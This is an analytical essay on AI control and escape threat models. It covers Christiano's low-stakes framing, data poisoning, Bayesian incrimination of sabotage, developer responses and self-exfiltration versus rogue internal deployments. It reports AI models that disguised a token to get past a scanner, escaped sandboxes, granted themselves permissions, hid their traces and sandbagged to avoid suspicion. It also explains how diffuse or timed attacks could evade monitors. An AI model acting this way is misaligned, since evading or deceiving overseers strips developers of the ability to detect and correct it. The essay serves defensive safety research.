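If a system with a harmful aim can't delete backups with the same access it uses to delete the data, it can't destroy the data for good in one act. It would also have to reach the backups, which an honest agent would seldom have a reason to do. Backups are less useful against gradual corruption, in which many small changes make a database unreliable. Suppose a company keeps daily copies for 30 days, and an agent falsifies a few records every day. If someone notices on day 60, every remaining copy already contains a month or more of false entries.

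### Low stakes

In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the AI system's decisions. They care only about its average behaviour over a period much longer than the developer needs to collect new data and retrain the system. This requires, among other things, that AI systems can't quickly corrupt the training process or seize control of resources from people.

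Christiano makes the idea precise with two quantities. The first, ρ, is an upper limit on how much one decision can change the expected value of the outcome, assuming the system behaves well afterwards. The second, *k*, is the number of decisions the system makes before retraining corrects it. Their product, ρ*k*, is roughly the most damage the system can do in that time.

Christiano wants the system's total shortfall, compared with a system that shares its developer's aims, to grow no faster than ρ*k*√*T*, where *T* is the total number of decisions. If the system makes a hundred times as many decisions, this limit grows only tenfold, so the average shortfall it allows per decision falls. The limit is of little use if ρ*k* is as large as everything the developer wants to protect. Christiano acknowledges that he can't easily prove such a limit for neural networks, though he thinks something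 similar is likely to hold.

Suppose an agent can approve refunds of up to £20 and makes 500 decisions before it is retrained. If wrong refunds are the only damage it can do, ρ*k* is £10,000. If the company raises the agent's limit to £20,000, ρ*k* becomes £10 million. If it keeps the £20 limit but retrains the agent a tenth as often, ρ*k* becomes £100,000. The model is the same in all three cases, so whether the stakes are low depends on how it is deployed.

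Low stakes and recoverability are also different properties. Retraining can stop the agent from approving more bad refunds, but it doesn't get back the money already paid. Christiano's condition allows losses that nobody can reverse, as long as they are small. The nightly training setup could fail the condition because one batch of data could corrupt the training process within a day. The 60-day setup could meet it if someone reliably checked the data in time.

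A low-stakes deployment can still be dangerous. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces spread over thousands of days. AI systems could make that world steadily worse if people did not understand the individual steps. The safeguards rule out concentrated threats but leave diffuse ones. Retraining would not help much, since the developer needs to recognise bad decisions to train the system out of them.

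### Does delay also hide harm?

A delay gives the developer more time to catch a problem, but it can also remove the reason to look for one. Crane noticed the missing database within minutes, whereas a poisoned batch in storage causes no outage to alert anyone. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that collections of synthetic training data are typically too large for anyone to check in full, and that a planted backdoor can stay dormant until its trigger appears. A 60-day window helps only if someone examines the data before it closes.

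The benefit of waiting depends on how much checking happens in the meantime. If reviewers have a 2% chance of finding the fault each day, they have a 66% chance of finding it by day 54. If their daily chance is 0.1%, they have only a 5% chance by then. Both figures assume that each day's check is independent, and a reviewer who repeats the same faulty test every day gains nothing from the extra time.

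Some evidence suggests that AI reviewers often miss such faults. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) reports that AI agents flagged poisoned datasets in only 6.0% of 450 runs, and that no combination of agent and instructions did better than 14%. At 6% per check, a company would need twelve independent checks for at least an even chance of finding the fault. The experiments tested ready-made agents on data that outsiders had poisoned, so a purpose-built review of a company's own data might do better.

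Someone also has to act on what the reviewer finds. Anthropic's monitors flagged two incidents in which Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but a later stage of the pipeline did not pass them on to a researcher. Anthropic thinks this was probably because that stage focuses on its high-risk pathways. In the recovery inequality, the time to find therefore continued past the first alert.

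A reviewer who finds the fault may also have more to undo than expected. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports on models trained on synthetic records of agents at work, some of which included harmful actions such as shutting down another agent's process. After training, the models leaked confidential information 24.9% of the time, up from 4.6%. The paper concludes that the tendency ran through the whole record, so filtering out the harmful actions would not make the data safe. In the 60-day example, deleting a few bad entries on day 30 might therefore leave the problem in place. The five days would have to be enough to replace the whole batch, perhaps with one written by a different model.

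Anthropic suggests that delay may still favour the developer, because poisoned data written today would have to get past later data reviews, audits and monitoring, which it expects to be stronger than today's. It considers this only weak reassurance. With code backdoors, delay may also help the attacker, because a later model may be better at finding and using a weakness than the model that planted it.

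The objection is correct that a long time to harm does not by itself make an action recoverable. But the 60-day setup, unlike nightly training, lets a company schedule a proper check before day 54, using a different method from the one that missed the fault the first time.

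## What does it cost an AI system to be caught?

If a reviewer finds a poisoned batch of training data in time, the company throws it away and its next model is unharmed. What happens to the system that wrote the batch depends on whether the company thinks it did so on purpose. The company will correct the data and let the system go on writing more if it takes the batch for a mistake, but if it thinks the act was deliberate, it may cut off the system's access, search everything else it has written and retrain it.

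The cost to an AI system of being caught is a setback to the outcome it is pursuing, such as lost access or undone work. This cost depends on how strongly the action shows bad intent (its incrimination) and on how the developer responds.

### How much one action proves

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how incrimination works:

odds of bad intent after an action = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

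The likelihood ratio introduced earlier measures how incriminating an action is. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that its model has bad intent, which is odds of 1 to 99. The model then uploads its weights to an unknown server, which a system with bad intent is 10,000 times as likely to do as an honest one. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 10,000 to 99, or a probability of about 99%.

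A suspicious bug might have a ratio of only 1.05. One such bug changes almost nothing, but the ratios of independent bugs multiply, so 100 of them have a combined ratio of about 131 (1.05^100).

| Evidence | Combined ratio | Probability of bad intent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1% |
| One upload of the weights | 10,000 | 99% |
| One suspicious bug | 1.05 | 1.05% |
| 10 suspicious bugs, pooled | 1.6 | 1.6% |
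| 100 suspicious bugs, pooled | 131 | 57% |

It would take 189 bugs to provide as much evidence as the single upload. The result for 100 bugs depends heavily on the assumptions. If the true ratio is 1.03, the probability is 16% instead of 57%. If all the bugs come from one wrong assumption that the model copied into every file, together they provide little more evidence than one bug.

The ratio of 1.05 also has to reflect what the bugs look like, for example that they tend to sit where an intruder could use them. If it reflects only how often bugs occur, with an honest model putting one in 10% of its software updates and a saboteur in 10.5%, then each clean update counts slightly in the model's favour. A model with bugs in 100 of 1,000 updates matches the honest rate, and once reviewers include the 900 clean updates, the probability of bad intent is about 0.9%, slightly lower than where it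 started.

### Which deployment details make an action incriminating?

As with the shared tally of odd changes, the 57% figure requires someone to see all 100 bugs together. Ten teams that each found ten bugs in their own logs would each get only 1.6%. Reviewers of pooled logs can also find blatant acts in logs that nobody read at the time, as Anthropic did when it reviewed its evaluation runs.

The same problem can occur within a single session. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been given. A scanner detected a login token and blocked the attempt, so the model disguised the token and carried on. OpenAI concluded that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when the steps together lead to something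 nobody would approve. It has since built a monitor that reads the whole session as it develops. Detecting sabotage spread over hundreds of sessions would require pooling evidence from all of them.

Pooling also brings in a lot of harmless work, and a reviewer can miss the evidence among it. On a difficult benchmark, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged 87% of the bad transcripts, but only 32% after testers surrounded each one with 400,000 tokens of harmless work. Anthropic notes that this test is harsher than its real setup, where the monitor runs many times during a long transcript.

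A second detail is the normal error rate. In the earlier example of botched experiments, an honest assistant failed 10% of the time and a saboteur 12%, which is 1.2 times as often. If honest assistants failed only 1% of the time, a saboteur who added the same two failures per hundred would fail three times as often. Sabotage is therefore easier to recognise in a reliable model. Anthropic's staff already expect Mythos Preview to write vulnerable code, overclaim results and make simple mistakes that cause a safety technique to look worse than it is. They check its work for this reason, but they are also not surprised when they find one of these faults.

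Clear rules matter because they determine what an honest system would do. Suppose a company forbids its agents to read the model's weights. An honest agent might still read them out of confusion in one session in 100,000, while a saboteur might do so in one in ten. A read is then 10,000 times as likely in a saboteur's session as in an honest agent's. If the job is to test the weights for faults, both agents read them in nearly every session, so the company learns nothing from seeing it happen. Granting a permission therefore shortens the route to harm and makes the remaining steps look more innocent. The company then has to rely on a later step, such as sending the weights somewhere, to find out what the agent is doing.

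Contradictory rules have a similar effect. OpenAI told its long-horizon model to post the results of one experiment only to the company's internal Slack. The model instead followed the benchmark's own instructions, which said to submit them publicly on GitHub. That choice alone is weak evidence against the model, because it may have been confused about which instruction to follow. But the sandbox blocked outside access, and the model spent an hour finding a way around the block, which is much harder to explain as confusion.

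### What developers do after catching a model

In its risk assessment for Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes how it would respond to strange behaviour. Someone reports the problem on the company's internal Slack, and staff decide how much effort an investigation deserves. Where appropriate, Anthropic expects to:

- reverse the consequences of the action
- look for similar actions and reverse those as well
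- change its security or monitoring to prevent a repeat in the short term
- update its training to prevent one in the medium term
- study the root cause, and possibly tell the public.

The search for similar actions would damage a diffuse campaign the most, because one discovery can undo months of work, as with the thirty dormant flaws. A model that steals its weights in an afternoon has no earlier work to lose.

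This plan also leaves a gap for diffuse threats. Anthropic says it is less likely to investigate failures that are rare and have no clear path to a major incident, and the individual actions in a diffuse campaign may fit that description. It has not tested how well its follow-up investigations catch misaligned models. It expects them to catch blatant misalignment, and doubts that Mythos Preview could talk its way out of them, but says they may miss subtler cases where the evidence is ambiguous. Even in those cases, an investigation might lead to changes in training, so the system could be altered without anyone having proved its intent.

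Anthropic has already responded this way once. During pilot use inside the company, early versions of Mythos Preview gave themselves extra privileges and took destructive shortcuts. Anthropic added training exercises that provoke such behaviour and penalise it. Some begin after the misbehaviour, so that the model learns to admit what went wrong. The exercises give no reward for finishing the task, because such a reward could have taught the model to do the same things less visibly.

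After incidents like the disguised token, OpenAI paused all internal use of its long-horizon model. It wrote new tests based on what the model had done, trained it to remember instructions for longer and gave the new monitor the power to pause a session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and, as of July 2026, had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

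After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on any job that could execute code. It says that meeting its new security standards has caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer.

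Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Mills and Sabin (2026) point out in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company had previously said it would not need to pause if its guardrails were followed.

In September, another OpenAI research model got around its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, which left people unsure whether it was supposed to stop. Although the evidence was good, it took about two and a half hours for someone to shut the run down by hand. OpenAI has since introduced a central system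 called Control Room, which it says can halt any research job within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop.

OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October with internet access barred. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research had found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but neither organisation has verified the fixes.

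Being caught could discourage an AI system from misbehaving only if the developer then does something it would not have done otherwise. If the developer would have paused anyway, the system loses nothing extra by misbehaving. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports him as saying that no specific incident had prompted the decision. OpenAI likewise stressed that its August measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

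The pauses at OpenAI lasted days or weeks, but the tighter restrictions that followed are mostly still in place. The restrictions apply to every model that works in the same environment, including models that did nothing wrong. A route that took one step before September, because of a gap in the sandbox, may now take several. Catching one act can therefore change how many steps later threats require.

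### How the cost changes the route

The size of the developer's response can move a threat from one end of the spectrum to the other. Imagine a system that weighs consequences and has two routes to the same goal. The blatant route succeeds 30% of the time and gets the system caught the other 70%. The deniable route succeeds 20% of the time, gets the system caught 10% of the time, and achieves nothing the other 70%. If the system values success at 100 and being caught at −*L*, the expected value is 30 − 0.7*L* for the blatant route and 20 − 0.1*L* for the deniable one.

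The blatant route is best for the system when *L* is below about 17, the deniable route is best between about 17 and 200, and doing nothing is best above 200. The model, its goal and its tools are the same in all three cases. A system that its developer will retire next week regardless of what it does has a small *L*, so it has more reason to choose the blatant route than one that expects years of further use.

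Anthropic considers the possibility that a model decides it must not risk being caught, and so either never misbehaves or does so only in ways that would go unnoticed for many months. Its good behaviour in important deployments would then be poor evidence of its aims. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that its models up to Claude Opus 4.6 worked this way, because it would have expected to see some clumsier failures first.

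Anthropic suggests that the benefit of catching Mythos Preview trying to exfiltrate itself arguably outweighs the damage if it succeeded. It reasons that this model could do relatively little with a copy of itself outside the company, whereas a failed attempt would give the developer unusually clear evidence and time to prepare. The damage would outweigh the benefit for a model that could support itself and cause serious harm once outside.

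### Could a system attack exactly once?

A system that wanted to limit its exposure might try to make a single blatant attack and then behave well for ever. Anthropic argues that this is hard to arrange if separate copies of the model decide independently whether to attack. Say there are *n* good opportunities, and the model attacks on each with probability *q*. (Here *n* counts opportunities, not harmful actions.) The chance of exactly one attack is

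*nq*(1 − *q*)^(*n* − 1),

because the attack could fall on any of the *n* opportunities and the model has to hold back on all the others. The derivative with respect to *q* is *n*(1 − *q*)^(*n* − 2) × (1 − *nq*), which is zero when *q* = 1/*n*. So the best the model can do is to attack at a rate that produces one attack on average. Its chance of attacking exactly once is then (1 − 1/*n*)^(*n* − 1), and its chance of attacking either never or at least twice is

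1 − (1 − 1/*n*)^(*n* − 1).

With three opportunities this is about 56%. As *n* grows it approaches 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%. The formula printed in Anthropic's assessment omits the "1 −", so it gives the chance of exactly one attack, but the percentages beside it match the correct formula.

The 63% includes cases with one attack and cases with several. For large *n*, the model never attacks 37% of the time, attacks exactly once 37% of the time, and attacks at least twice 26% of the time. Anthropic uses the argument to support the stronger claim that Mythos Preview would probably attack several times if it attacked at all, but the calculation doesn't show this, because only 42% of the cases with at least one attack have a second. A second attack would be more likely than not in those cases only if the model averaged more than about 1.26 attacks overall. A model that attacks less often than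 this will usually attack once or not at all.

Still, the argument is useful to a developer. If monitors have a 70% chance of catching each attack, independently of the others, a single attack escapes 30% of the time, but two both escape only 9% of the time. Anthropic also has some evidence that its models would struggle to control how often they attack. It asked them to perform a harmless action at a specified low frequency. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 could do this when they had an obvious source of randomness and a strategy for using it, while Mythos Preview did worse. In more realistic conditions without those aids, all the models' rates fell to zero.

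A model might instead wait for its best opportunity. Anthropic tested this with SHADE-Arena, a set of exercises in which a model must complete a hidden side task while doing ordinary work. When Mythos Preview was told to try only where it was confident of staying hidden, it attempted only one task and succeeded unnoticed on it about 35% of the time. The same instruction lowered its success rate on a second benchmark. The tests did not closely match any of the real threats, so they are limited evidence that the model can't identify its best opportunities.

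The independence assumption fails if copies can tell one another that an attack has already happened. Anthropic expects that at least one person would probably notice a complex plan spreading to hundreds of copies over a few days. OpenAI's experience with the message board showed that the discovery may still not lead to a response. The calculation also leaves out attacks whose success discourages further ones, for instance by changing the model's weights. Anthropic itself makes an exception for these attacks.

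### Systems that do not weigh the cost

This reasoning about routes assumes a system that takes the developer's response into account. Consequences will not deter a system that never considers them, and most of the misbehaviour that developers have seen looks like it came from such systems. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview occasionally ignored instructions and common sense to get past a technical obstacle, even at the risk of damage. The behaviour was usually overt, and typically consistent with trying to finish the assigned task. OpenAI's long-horizon model likewise wrote, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was getting round the scanner.

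The objection is a good one when it comes to prediction. A developer that assumed its models would avoid blatant acts because they had a lot to lose would have been wrong repeatedly in 2026. It should expect some concentrated threats even from systems that would have done better to act deniably.

There are exceptions, though. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes an early version of Mythos Preview that inserted code to give itself a permission it lacked, then removed the traces and called the removal innocent tidying. When a tool translated the model's internal activity into words, the translation labelled the removal a "cleanup to avoid detection". In another case, the model had several unfairly good answers to a test and deliberately submitted a worse one to look less suspicious. Anthropic's monitors found such dishonesty or concealment in fewer than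 two in a million of the model's responses. That figure includes only concealment the monitors recognised, so the true rate could be higher.

Even where deterrence fails, how incriminating an act is determines what the developer can learn from it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that its model has a hidden harmful goal, a 9% chance that it is merely reckless about finishing tasks, and a 90% chance that it is neither. A model of either bad kind would break out of a sandbox in one run in ten, and a well-behaved model would do so by mistake in one run in 100,000. After a breakout, the developer can be almost certain that the model is one of the bad kinds, but the chance of a hidden goal has risen only to about 10%. The breakout doesn't help the developer tell recklessness from a hidden goal, because both kinds of model break out equally often.

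If the model also hides what it did, the developer learns more. Say a model with a hidden goal would hide its act half the time and a reckless one 1% of the time. Seeing the model hide its act then raises the chance that it has a hidden goal from 10% to about 85%. Records of what a model did after breaking a rule, and of how it described the act to its user, are therefore worth keeping even when nobody disputes the breach.

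## Is escape from the lab's safeguards one act or a long campaign?

A model that breaks out of a sandbox and covers its tracks is usually still running on its developer's computers, so the developer can stop it once someone notices. An escape goes further and leaves a copy of the model running without the developer's safeguards, either on an outside computer (self-exfiltration) or in the developer's datacentre (a rogue internal deployment).

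### Simple to start, hard to finish

In a 2024 Redwood Research essay, Shlegeris argues that starting a rogue deployment may be simple, but causing a catastrophe would take either a few wildly superhuman actions or a large number of more ordinary ones. He thinks that if a model does its research with direct access to its own weights and the chips to run them on, about twenty lines of simple code might be enough to start a rogue deployment with a serious chance of leading to catastrophe.

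An AI system trying to cause a catastrophe would have good reason to escape first. The escape would take only a few actions under the lab's safeguards and monitoring, and the thousands of actions that follow would happen without them. A developer that counted all of these actions as chances to intervene would greatly overestimate how many it has.

Anthropic makes the first stage sound harder, saying that Claude Mythos Preview would need considerable planning and knowledge of the company's systems to leak weights undetected. The two accounts are compatible, because Shlegeris's twenty lines assume a model that already has access to the weights, while Anthropic is describing a company that protects them with security measures. Shlegeris also says the danger depends on the interface through which the AI works. If the interface only accepts questions and returns text, the model has no access to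 weights it could copy or chips to run them on.

His condition is reassuring only if the company can get its work done under it. Some research on a model, such as examining its internal workings, requires access to the weights. Mythos Preview has no permission to manage access controls, but Anthropic says the model has the opportunity to perform most of the actions in its risk pathways, and that limited affordances alone can't rule out any of them.

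### Four setups for the same escape

Consider an illustrative model whose weights take up 2 terabytes. The table shows how each form of escape would change across four setups.

| Setup | Self-exfiltration | Rogue internal deployment |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can read the weights and has an open network connection | A few blatant steps, with a transfer of about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits a second | A few steps, if the agent also has chips to use |
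| The agent reaches the model only through an interface | The agent must first gain access to the weights | The agent must first gain access to the weights or special privileges on the interface |
| The agent can read the weights, but the company limits transfers to 10 gigabytes a day and two people must approve any release of weights | 200 days, and two people have a chance to refuse | Same as in the first setup |
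| The weights are already public | Almost nothing left to steal | Still a threat, because the copy would use the company's chips and internal access |

The transfer times come from dividing the size of the weights by the connection speed. Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits, which takes 1,600 seconds to transfer at 10 billion bits a second. At 10 gigabytes a day, transferring those 2,000 gigabytes takes 200 days.

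Shlegeris thinks that a limit on uploads might make it really easy to detect weights leaving a datacentre. One reason is that the weights are large compared with ordinary traffic. A reply of 2,000 characters takes up about 2 kilobytes, so a limit of 10 gigabytes a day leaves room for about 5 million replies. The weights take up about 2 terabytes, as much as a billion replies. A company with more outgoing traffic would need a higher limit, and at 1 terabyte a day the transfer would take two days.

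The value of two-person approval depends on whether the two people judge independently. If each would wrongly approve a release 10% of the time, and they decide independently, both would approve it 1% of the time. If the second person trusts the first, both would approve it 10% of the time.

Neither measure affects the right-hand column, since a rogue internal deployment involves no outgoing transfer. This is Shlegeris's main reason for thinking that the internal kind might be the bigger problem. He is optimistic about simple ways to prevent exfiltration, but he thinks it would be very hard to rule out a rogue internal deployment if a model had full access to its weights and substantial computing power, even if a weaker, trusted model monitored its work. He is unsure how burdensome it would be to require careful enough monitoring of all internal use.

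The two forms differ even more when the weights are public. In his own Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt argues that self-exfiltration adds relatively little danger if the weights are already public or many groups have stolen them. A newly escaped copy would have to compete for money and computing power with everyone else running the model, including any other rogue copies. He still thinks the escape would be bad, because he would rather a copy be controlled by people than by a rogue AI. A copy inside the developer's datacentre doesn't face the same competition and can interfere with work that no outsider can reach.

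The restrictions in the second setup add steps to both forms of escape. Most of these steps would look suspicious, since an agent that needs only an interface for its job has little reason to seek out the weights behind it. The escape takes longer and gives reviewers more to notice, but it still does not resemble a year of slightly poor research.

### Is a 200-day transfer one action or many?

Whether an escape is one act or a long campaign depends on how often someone has a chance to stop the transfer. If a single command starts the transfer and nobody examines the outgoing traffic, it is one action lasting 200 days. If someone examines the traffic every day, the same transfer could count as 200 actions. If each daily check had an independent 1% chance of detecting the transfer, the company would have an 87% chance of detecting it before it finished.

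Even if the transfer is slowed down, any one day's traffic would still be strong evidence of bad intent to a reviewer who recognised it. With daily checks, the transfer therefore consists of many actions that are each highly incriminating. It belongs in the bottom-left cell of the table that crossed these two properties, with the thousands of open messages on the programmers' wiki.

The limit does give the company more time to stop the transfer. A model normally needs all its weights to run properly, so an unfinished copy is of little use. If the company discovers the transfer on day 150 of 200, three-quarters of the weights have gone, but engineers can still block the rest. On the open network, they would have to discover and stop the transfer within 27 minutes.

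A slow copy may also be out of date by the time it is complete. Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview in April 2026, and four months later its *Risk Report* (2026) covered a newer model, Mythos 5. At 10 gigabytes a day, only about 60% of the illustrative model's weights would have been copied out in those four months. An older model could still do harm, but it would be competing with better ones from the start.

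### What happens after the launch?

Anthropic also divides self-exfiltration into two stages: starting the escape and continuing to run outside the lab. The first would probably involve a number of highly suspicious actions, so the company has only a few actions to catch when it could most easily intervene. In the second, the escaped copy would have to pay for or steal computing power and avoid detection. Anthropic expects this to require sustained effort at complex tasks that are probably near or beyond the limits of Mythos Preview's abilities.

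Even if there were thousands of those later steps, the threat would not be diffuse from the company's point of view, because its monitors would not be running on the outside computer and its staff could not switch the copy off there. Cloud providers, banks or the police might notice some of the steps. The company should therefore classify exfiltration by the steps needed to get the weights out, and treat the later campaign as a reason why the escape might fail.

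A lab can sometimes notice an escape plan before the model acts on it. Anthropic thinks a successful exfiltration would be so complex that Mythos Preview would probably have to make its plan obvious in its written reasoning. The model might also fail at its first attempt, and Anthropic expects its monitoring would probably detect the failure in time to add protections. These arguments are less reassuring for Shlegeris's simplest case, because a model might need very little written planning to produce twenty lines of code.

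Exfiltration can also cause harm without a long campaign. Anthropic points out that an outside server may be less secure than its own, which would give criminals or other attackers a new place to steal the weights from. They could do this even if the model failed to support itself, so a few actions may be enough for dangerous people to obtain the weights. The model would have to do much more to become self-sufficient and gain power.

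#### A rogue deployment that stays inside

Anthropic's assessment describes a persistent rogue internal deployment as an instance of the model that runs unmonitored on the company's systems for a long time. It might be a complete copy with its own chips, or a program with special access to a copy the company already runs. Anthropic says that, unlike in the assessment's other pathways, even one successful launch could have serious consequences. It also thinks a model could plausibly launch one for an ordinary reason, such as getting around a permission or usage limit.

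The developer can still find a deployment inside the company for as long as it runs. Chips that can run advanced models are extremely valuable, and Anthropic says many of its staff do work that could lead them to notice unwanted use. A deployment that lasted for months would also face safeguards added after it began. Anthropic doubts that Mythos Preview could act coherently and covertly for that long. Even so, it considers its compute monitoring and its other monitoring only weak mitigating factors for this pathway.

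Anthropic classifies rogue deployments that last less than a few days under a different pathway, the targeted undermining of safety research. An invented example shows why duration matters. Suppose a launch takes three steps, each with a 30% chance that someone notices, and the company then has a 5% chance of finding the deployment on each day it runs. The chance that it launches and stays hidden is 31% for two days but about 1.6% for 60 days. The company will therefore probably catch a deployment that needs two months to do serious harm, but the daily checks add little protection against one that needs only an afternoon.

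The boundary of a few days makes sense for a deployment that tampers with one experiment and disappears, but it works less well for one that exfiltrates weights. Anthropic gives weight exfiltration as an example of a quick and very damaging attack that a rogue deployment might carry out before anyone detected it. A deployment that lasted one afternoon and copied the weights to an outside server would fit the targeted-undermining entry by its duration and the self-exfiltration entry by its result.

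The amount of computing power a rogue deployment has also matters. Shlegeris thinks many plausible catastrophes begin with a rogue deployment that has only a little, such as ten chips for one hour. He expects that this could still allow thousands of unrestricted actions, which the model could use to look for a way to run for longer. Greenblatt is more worried about a deployment that uses a large share of the company's computing power, such as 25%. In a hypothetical datacentre with 100,000 chips, that would be 600,000 chip-hours a day, or 60,000 times as much as in Shlegeris's example.

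Staff who look for unexplained chip use would be much more likely to find a large rogue deployment than a small one. Greenblatt thinks a large one becomes most plausible once AI systems do most AI research and development by themselves, because people would then know much less about what the chips are doing. He also thinks it is quite unclear how feasible rogue internal deployments are, and he wants security experts to study the question. A small deployment could grow into a large one, so whether the threat is concentrated depends partly on how much computing power the harm requires.

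#### When no launch is needed

A model may not need to start a new deployment if its current one lacks safeguards. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that Anthropic, in a registration statement filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026, acknowledged that its monitoring does not cover every internal and external deployment. The company also warned that misaligned behaviour could allow models to operate outside intended controls.

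The agents behind the Hugging Face break-in were in a similar position, because OpenAI's staff had started them on evaluations that the company's monitors did not cover. They partly fit Shlegeris's definition of a rogue deployment, but not METR's. An agent in that position doesn't have to do anything to escape monitoring. A company that looks only for unauthorised deployments would miss it, so the company should also check which authorised deployments lack the usual safeguards.

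### METR's assessment of four companies

The best evidence on whether real agents could launch and sustain a rogue deployment comes from METR's pilot assessment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which covers 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which non-public information it could disclose in the public report, which it then wrote and released in May.

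METR assessed each company as a whole, whereas most earlier assessments examined a single model at its release. This approach suits the threat because an internal rogue deployment can begin before a model is public, and the company controls permissions and monitoring. METR organised its evidence into means (the harmful actions agents were able to take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards).

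METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent. The first stage of an escape, launching a copy, is largely a software task, but the second, keeping the copy hidden from people who are looking for it, requires the abilities in which the agents were weaker.

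METR found that agents often deceived people or went beyond their instructions on hard tasks. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR documented 44 incidents, including sandbox escapes and attempts by agents to cover up their actions. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power. The agents broke rules to finish tasks. That motive might lead an agent to launch a small rogue deployment, but it gives the agent little reason to maintain the deployment once the task is over.

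The evidence on opportunity was mixed. The companies' monitoring systems varied in quality but had caught many instances of harmful behaviour. METR also found that none of the companies' most capable models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them out. A monitor that reads this written reasoning therefore has a good chance of finding a complicated plan.

METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have hidden one of significant scale from an active investigation or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. Both limits apply only after the company becomes suspicious, so they are less reassuring about a small deployment that nobody is looking for. OpenAI's slow response to its agents' message board shows that a company can have evidence of a problem for weeks before acting.

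METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. Any company could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its information. The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public details, and METR noted this only when it considered the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the main findings. But the companies had no right to approve the public report, which made METR more independent than in its earlier work with them.

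METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, which limits the use of its conclusion for classifying threats. Readers can't match the conclusion to one of the four setups in the table, or work out which company's agents would need the fewest steps. The finding that "small rogue deployments were plausible" covers a group of companies whose permissions and monitoring may have differed a great deal.

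The finding will also go out of date quickly. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. Its later work on Anthropic's August report has been narrower. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal version of that report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more non-public data but concerned the acceleration of AI research. Neither review repeats the assessment of all four companies, so the conclusion from early 2026 is not grounds for reassurance about the agents in use at the end of the year.

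### Which form of escape is worse?

Greenblatt ranks rogue internal deployments above self-exfiltration mainly because of computing power. A copy outside the company would probably have far less of it than the company does, so competitors with equally good models would outpace it. A copy inside might use a large share of the company's chips and gain permission to alter any program running there. Greenblatt argues that if it could do both without getting caught, it would in effect control the company's core operations and could conduct its own AI research, develop weapons and sabotage the company's alignment work.

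Anthropic reaches a similar ranking for Mythos Preview. It says that even if the model exfiltrated its weights and maintained an outside operation, its potential for major or irreversible harm would be low compared with most other pathways. It counts these limited stakes as a moderate mitigating factor, a stronger one than the security around the weights. It doesn't argue that the stakes are similarly limited for internal deployments.

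Greenblatt and Anthropic disagree mainly about how dangerous a copy outside the lab could be. Greenblatt thinks a sufficiently capable copy could be lethal if attacking is much easier than defending, or if the world spends too little on defence. It might also ally itself with a government that has plenty of computing power but could not steal the model. Anthropic's rating covers a single model that would struggle to support itself, so both could be right about the systems they have in mind. It would be a mistake to apply that rating to a more capable model just because the pathway has the same name.

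The rating already seemed to be going out of date by the summer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". In its November review, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from automated research were low for Anthropic's models as of 15 July, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for such risks. Greater automation of research would also bring Anthropic closer to the conditions in which Greenblatt thinks a large internal deployment is most plausible.

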